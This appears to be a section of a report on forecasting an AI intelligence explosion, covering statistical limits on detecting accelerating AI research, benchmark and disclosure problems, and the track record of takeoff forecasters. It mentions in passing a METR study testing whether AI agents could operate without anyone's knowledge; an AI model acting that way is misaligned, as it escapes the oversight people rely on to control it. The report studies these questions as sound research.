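Outsiders now depend mostly on what companies agree to share. OpenAI published figures in September and says that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic published measurements the same month, which show that the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Each company uses its own definitions, so the figures are hard to compare. OpenAI's "researchers", for instance, include people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

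Auditors have seen more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a study published that spring. That study tested whether AI agents could operate without anyone's knowledge, so it does not replace METR's later work on acceleration at Anthropic. Nobody has published a comparable acceleration study of the other three companies.

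Confidential reports would reassure companies that fear helping their rivals. The March proposal suggests that governments might collect industry-wide totals, but these could hide a speedup at a single company, which is where a short window may well begin. If one of five equal companies tripled its pace and the others did not change, the average pace would rise by only 40%. A government would therefore need to see each company's figures separately.

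### A limit on early detection

Even an ideal observer who saw every software improvement as it arrived would need time to tell accelerating progress from steady progress, and Li and colleagues calculate how much. Their observer has to decide whether improvements keep arriving at the same average rate, so that software grows exponentially, or whether each one raises the arrival rate of the next by a fixed factor. The observer knows the initial rate and the factor, and decides once, after a fixed number of improvements.

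When each improvement has only a small effect on the rate, the number the observer needs is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) × l^(−2/3)

Here z depends on the error rate the observer will tolerate, which is the same for false alarms and missed explosions. A normally distributed quantity has that probability of being more than z standard deviations above its mean, so z is 1.645 at 5% error. Each improvement raises the natural logarithm of the arrival rate by l. If each improvement makes software better by a fraction h, then l = (λ − β) × ln(1 + h), with λ and β as in the growth equation.

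The powers come from how slowly the evidence builds up. After k improvements, the logarithms of the two possible rates differ by kl, and the next waiting time adds about (kl)² to the evidence. Over n improvements this adds up to about S = l²n³/3. The two possibilities then lie √S standard deviations apart, so a cut-off halfway between them is √S/2 from each. Setting √S/2 equal to z gives n³ = 12z²/l². The first few improvements add almost no evidence because the two rates have hardly diverged.

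If λ − β is 0.39, as in the worked example, and each improvement is 10%, then l is 0.39 × 0.0953, or 0.0372, so each improvement raises the arrival rate by 3.8%. At 5% error, (12z²)^(1/3) is 3.19 and l^(−2/3) is 8.98. Their product is 28.6, so the observer needs about 29 improvements. Li and colleagues' exact calculation gives 30.

At the worked example's initial growth rate, improvements of 10% arrive every 0.62 months on average, and each average wait is 0.9635 times the one before:

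first 30 improvements: 0.62 × (1 − 0.9635^30) / (1 − 0.9635) ≈ 11.4 months

all improvements: 0.62 / (1 − 0.9635) ≈ 17.0 months

The observer can therefore tell a short window from a long one when about two thirds of the expected time has passed and 5.6 months remain. By then, software is 17 times as good as it was at the start and is improving three times as fast.

| Each improvement adds | Improvements needed (formula) | Improvements needed (exact) | Expected months until the decision | Expected months until infinity | Pace at the decision, relative to the start |
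|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 130 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 11.4 | 17.0 | 3 times |
| 100% | 8 | 9 | 17.3 | 19.0 | 11 times |
| 900% | 3 | 5 | 24.9 | 25.2 | 89 times |

Early warning is much easier if progress comes from many small improvements than if it comes from a few breakthroughs. Nobody knows which of these is closer to real AI research, and Li and colleagues say that the size of an improvement doesn't correspond directly to anything observable.

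A real observer would also have to estimate the initial rate. Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that doing so from the same data would require about 1.6 times as many improvements. In the 10% case, that is about 46 improvements, which would take about 14 of the 17 months. If the observer does not know l either, no fixed number of improvements is enough for every case, because the acceleration could be arbitrarily slight. Repeating the test after every improvement will also produce more false alarms, unless the observer makes the test stricter.

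An explosion is somewhat easier to distinguish from a slowdown than from steady growth. With a λ of 0.81, which gives an r of 0.80, the same approximation implies that about 22 improvements of 10% would be enough, or roughly nine and a half months.

The limit applies only to an observer who relies on the timing of improvements. Someone who also knew how much of the research AI was doing, or how the company divided its chips, could have good reason to expect acceleration before improvements started coming faster. Li and colleagues also count time from the point when AI has fully automated research, but uplift and research taste can be measured before then.

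### Why the end date stays uncertain

In Li and colleagues' model, the forecast error shrinks only in proportion to the time left before the event. If each improvement is 10%, the standard deviation is always about 14% of the expected remaining time, or 2.3 months when 17 months remain and 2.3 days when 17 days remain.

This happens because each improvement shortens all later average waits by the same factor, so the rest of the process is always a faster copy of the whole, with the same relative uncertainty. The time already spent waiting for an improvement also does not help predict when it will come, since the model assumes that an improvement is equally likely to arrive at any moment until it does. If each improvement doubles software quality, the standard deviation rises to 37% of the remaining time, because the outcome depends on only a few long waits.

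The result assumes that the observer already knows λ, β and the size of the improvements. In practice people would learn about these as the process went on, but that wouldn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance in the remaining waits.

For anyone who needs time to prepare, the current doubling time is therefore a better trigger than a forecast date. Suppose a government needs twelve months to respond and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time. Li and colleagues calculate that, if each improvement doubles software quality, the government must start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In the worked example, the doubling time is already 4.5 months when AI takes over the research, so the government would have to start before then.

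### What real observers have to work with

The ideal observer counts improvements, but even a company's own researchers might disagree about what to count. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Li and colleagues point out that observers see manuscripts, experiments and model releases, which are not the same as ideas that work.

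Progress is easier to quantify with benchmarks, but they become less informative as scores approach the maximum. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether AI can reproduce published results. AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and was close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Scores that high cannot rise faster even if the models improve faster, so the benchmark can make an acceleration look like a slowdown.

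Harder tests are expensive. To time two skilled people on each of 50 new tasks that take 32 hours, an evaluator has to pay for 3,200 hours of work, or $480,000 at $150 an hour. Each time the time horizon doubles, the cost of the same number of tasks doubles too. Eventually the tasks also take too long to time. A person needs about a year to complete a 2,000-hour task, and at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, AI's horizon would grow tenfold while the evaluator waited for the result.

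METR's analysis of Anthropic's index showed how much a measured acceleration depends on the spacing of the hardest tasks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI capability has this problem. A one-degree rise means the same amount of extra heat anywhere on a temperature scale, but a benchmark can show only that one model is better than another, not by how much.

Some measures avoid this problem because they have natural units. For example, a company can record how much computing power it needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and how many months pass before that amount halves. If the halving time keeps getting shorter, software progress is accelerating on that task, whatever scale anyone uses for intelligence. But such a measure covers only performance that AI has already reached, and outsiders cannot calculate it for models they have never seen.

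The strongest models are unreleased and much of the evidence about them is confidential, as METR's redacted assessment shows. Learning about improvements late can by itself use up most of the warning time. In the example with 10% improvements, the ideal observer has about 5.6 months left when the evidence becomes clear, while someone who learns of each improvement four months late has about seven weeks.

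## How far can forecasters' judgement and record be trusted?

Outsiders see the evidence about AI research late and incompletely, so most of them have to decide which forecasters to believe. Weather forecasters are easy to check because they issue thousands of forecasts, and anyone can count how often it rained on the days when they gave an 80% chance of rain. Nobody can check takeoff forecasts this way, because takeoff will happen at most once.

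### Why takeoff forecasts are hard to score

Testing a forecaster's probabilities takes many forecasts. If a forecaster gives 80% to events that happen 60% of the time, detecting the overconfidence with a 5% risk of error in either direction takes about 54 independent forecasts. A single event is much weaker evidence. If one forecaster gives a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2028 and another gives 10%, its arrival by then would favour the first by only 5 to 1, and its failure to arrive would favour the second by 1.8 to 1. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

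People may also disagree about whether a milestone has arrived. The Automated Coder milestone is defined by what a company would do if it had to choose between its engineers and its AI, and no company is likely to test this. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* adds that outsiders could be late to learn whether such a prediction was right if companies keep their most powerful models internal.

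The Forecasting Research Institute asks members of its expert panel, LEAP, when more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. This gives the question a clear answer, but one about the panel's opinion. The institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, because of an error involving this kind of framing.

Many forecasts are also conditional. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues made explicit that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If developers slow down and the milestone comes late, nobody can score the forecast. Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (2026) that a Swift Centre panel gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing will delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI by a year or more. Forecasters can also use the condition as an excuse.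 For example, a forecaster who had not said beforehand how long a slowdown must last could blame a miss on OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training in 2026.

Forecasters therefore rely on substitutes for ordinary scoring. They grade predictions that come due before takeoff, study how forecasts change over time, and backtest methods by asking what they would have predicted from earlier data alone.

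Backtesting can mislead because the modeller usually knows what happened next and may favour a curve that fits. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a similar reason to distrust claims that language models beat top human forecasters. Those claims rest on questions that had already resolved, so information about the answers can leak into the test.

A curve published in advance gives a fairer test. One example is the faster-than-exponential curve in the AI 2027 timeline model, which started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. On 8 May 2026, 13 months after the scenario came out, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The curve predicted that those 3.6 doublings would take 14 months.

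This is a good result for the curve, although Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's earlier trend. But a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the length of the curve's first doubling, fits nearly as well, predicting 16 months for the same rise. The curve reaches the model's threshold of ten work-years after 37 months, while the constant doubling time reaches it after 73. The test is good evidence against the older seven-month doubling time, which predicts 25 months for the rise, but it doesn't show which of the two faster curves to extend.

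### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the pace of real progress with the scenario's on each prediction, and estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the review estimated the real lead at no more than two months.

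The 65% depends on several choices the scenario's writers made. The 15 individual predictions have a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, but the writers preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Similarly, the time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the one they had originally drawn on a graph, which contained an error.

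In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75%, and the August update gave 70–90%. The August grading dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, so part of the rise may come from grading a different set of predictions. The update also lists some misses that have little to do with pace. In the scenario, by mid-2026 China's government is merging its companies' AI projects and the leading American company is secure against the best criminal hackers. Neither seems to have happened.

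The authors' predictions for the end of 2026 have erred in both directions.

| Measure | Prediction for the end of 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic, September) |
| AI's speed-up of software progress | 1.9 times | About 2.4 times at Anthropic |
| Time horizon at 80% success | About three work-weeks | Less than 27 hours |

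The revenue figure comes from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The AI Futures Project derived a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress from METR's assessment, which implies the 2.4 figure if software supplied half of earlier growth. The time horizon is at least two doublings short of the scenario's, or nearly eight months at METR's current doubling time. Revenue and the feedback loop are therefore ahead of the scenario, but the length of task that AI completes reliably is well behind it.

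A scenario is likely to get many details wrong even if the forecast behind it is sound. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that he and his co-authors tried to choose the most likely course for the main developments, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. He put the chance that the scenario had the AIs' exact goals right at perhaps 10% or 20%. Even if 15 independent details were each 60% likely, the chance of all of them coming true would be about 1 in 2,000.

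A more serious limit is that everything graded so far comes from before takeoff. The scenario's takeoff begins about 21 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 moves that to 32 months, or December 2027, and the authors stretch the takeoff itself in the same way, from one year to about a year and a half. But revenue and benchmark scores from 2025 are almost no evidence of how long a takeoff lasts.

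### How other forecasters did

Most other forecasts from the same period predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the total passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checkable proof for the prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations. Li and colleagues report that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, described the problem as apparently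 settled.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert on the LEAP panel, surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026, predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That forecast was out of date almost at once, because METR published a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

An older tournament fits the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people made forecasts in 2022 and that 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters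 more than experts.

Forecasters also overestimated some progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was little more than two hours. Todd finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

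The many underestimates are also less independent than they look. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. If others did the same, a single misjudgement caused misses on many benchmarks. The record is a good reason to expect fast progress on work that a computer can score, but a weaker reason to trust anyone's date for superintelligence.

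*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as unresolved and two as too early to grade. It rates one as clearly wrong, because the essay expected open models to fade and they did not. The scorecard also states what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to excuse a miss later.

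### Older forecasts

Some forecasts now coming due are decades old. In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the price of computing power and concluded that cheap computers would match the human brain in the 2020s. Since 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029. By 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected it around 2028.

People remember these dates partly because they look good beside the forecasts of 2026. If 20 forecasters each picked a year at random from the same century, the chance that at least one would be within two years of the right answer is nearly two in three. Moravec's argument was also about hardware, and a correct hardware forecast does not show that software of equal ability will follow.

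Von Foerster's 1960 population curve is the clearest failure, because its predicted date, 13 November 2026, has passed. The curve fit two thousand years of data well, but that did not show that the trend would continue.

Cotra has revised her forecasts repeatedly. She brought the median date in her brain-based forecast forward by about ten years in 2022, and in early 2026 she revised a set of predictions about AI agents a month after making them, because agents had improved faster than she expected, according to AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* (2026).

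### What revisions can show

The AI 2027 forecasters have published enough of their past views for others to study how they change their minds. The table gives their median dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, mostly from the AI Futures Project's own history.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
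| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Their medians for the Automated Coder also moved earlier during 2026. Kokotajlo's went from late 2029 in January to mid-2028 in April, and then to November 2027 in August. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030, and then to January 2030. In November the whole group concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

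Changes in the model caused much of the shift in 2025, while new measurements played a larger part in April 2026. By then, the AI Futures Project had shortened its estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone brings his forecast forward by about six months, roughly a third of his revision.

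Revisions can reveal errors because a forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now. Good forecasts therefore change in unpredictable directions. A forecaster whose probabilities keep moving the same way is probably reacting too little to each piece of evidence.

Median dates are an imperfect way to apply this test, because they can drift later even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose an event is equally likely to happen at any moment, with a median wait of five years. After a year without it, the median wait is still five years, so the median date has moved a year later. The probability that the event happens before the original date, however, stays at 50% on average, because it has a 13% chance of rising to 100% during that year and an 87% chance of falling to 43%. Forecasters who want others to check their revisions should publish probabilities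 for fixed dates.

Lifland's early record suggests that he somewhat underreacted to new evidence. Between 2021 and April 2025, his median forecast moved from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going the same way would have been one in 16. He recalls that in 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people who worked on AI safety were selected for believing in them. He attributes the move in mid-2024 partly to spending time around people who expected AI sooner.

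Since April 2025 the forecasts have moved later and then earlier, so they do not show the same steady drift. Large swings may be a reasonable response to strong evidence, or they may show that the earlier ranges were too narrow. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave 80% ranges for the Automated Coder. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so a two-year change in his median is small by comparison. Kokotajlo's ran only from January 2027 to April 2030, although his median had moved by about two years since January. Less than three months later, the group saw evidence to which Kokotajlo's model had assigned a probability below 4%. That looks more like overconfidence than bad luck, although one surprise cannot prove it.

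Tadepalli calls people's reactions to METR's assessment "suspiciously asymmetric". One way to test this is to check whether the same forecasters move their dates later when evidence points to slower progress, as Kokotajlo and Greenblatt did in 2025.

### Surveys, interviews and a pilot study

Surveys cover far more people than the few who build takeoff models. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Their median answers were 2047 for when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task and 2116 for when all occupations would be fully automatable.

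The 69-year gap is hard to defend. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so the second milestone should follow soon after the first. The respondents may have been thinking of adoption or physical labour, but the question was about feasibility. Sarma and colleagues report that even asking about the same milestone in different ways shifts the answer by 10 to 15 years.

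The published medians depend partly on how analysts processed the answers. Each respondent gave three answers, each pairing a year with a probability. Analysts then fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and combined the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the combining require judgement.

Opinions can also shift for no obvious reason. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found a median forecast of 2060 among researchers first contacted in 2019, close to the 2058 in a 2016 survey. But among people who answered in both 2016 and 2019, the median moved from 2062 to 2076.

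The LEAP panel answered more recently, in spring 2026. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. The overall median is closer to 2057 when the 20% chance of no AGI by 2100 is included. The panel defines AGI strictly, requiring it to be commercially available and to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

None of these surveys focused on takeoff. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about takeoff in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies.

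The interviews are better evidence about researchers' reasoning than about how many of them hold each view. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Field and colleagues found seven of them by searching the literature for terms such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who think the idea is not worth discussing were unlikely to be in the sample.

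METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) surveyed only eight experts and ten superforecasters on the most relevant question. They estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

| Event | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
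| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme effects on society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about acceleration once they assumed that AI could do month-long research projects. But even assuming a tenfold acceleration, they disagreed about its possible effects, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts mostly thought a threefold acceleration would imply AGI. The superforecasters were divided, and expected physical limits and human intervention to dampen its effects. Evidence about research speed would therefore settle only part of the argument over a decisive window.

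METR warns that the sample is small and that some participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The two-year period must start by January 2027, so the question will resolve within about two years. The forecast is one of the few about acceleration itself that anyone will be able to score, although a panel would first have to agree on how much effective compute had grown.

### Shared sources and incentives

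Over two weeks in November 2026, many forecasters moved their dates earlier, but most were reacting to the same METR assessment. Forecasters also advise one another. Cotra, for example, thanked Greenblatt for help with modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, mainly because an argument by Lifland and a colleague convinced him.

In a small research field, agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently. Averaging ten forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with one another reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.6 independent forecasts. Researchers who expect fast progress may also be more likely to join AI companies or write about takeoff, so the average published view may differ from the average view of everyone who knows the field equally well.

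Forecasters have competing incentives. Company leaders need to raise money, and predicting that powerful AI will arrive soon helps them do so. The AI Futures Project argues for a pause, and an early predicted date makes its case more urgent, but its reputation would suffer if the prediction proved wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of their review.

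### Forecasts that change behaviour

A takeoff forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can affect the event it predicts. Sarma and colleagues say takeoff models increasingly shape expectations and investment. If investors believe superintelligence is two years away, they may pay for the chips that bring it closer. A company that expects its rivals to automate research soon may move its own staff and computing power to the same goal.

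A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. When Lifland and colleagues announced their dates for 2027, they called for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement. If governments reached such an agreement and no Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in 2027, the missed date alone would not show whether the warning had worked or had never been needed. Forecasters can reduce this problem by publishing two probabilities for each date, one with a deliberate slowdown and one without, together with the chance of a slowdown. Critics could then score the forecast of a slowdown whatever happened.
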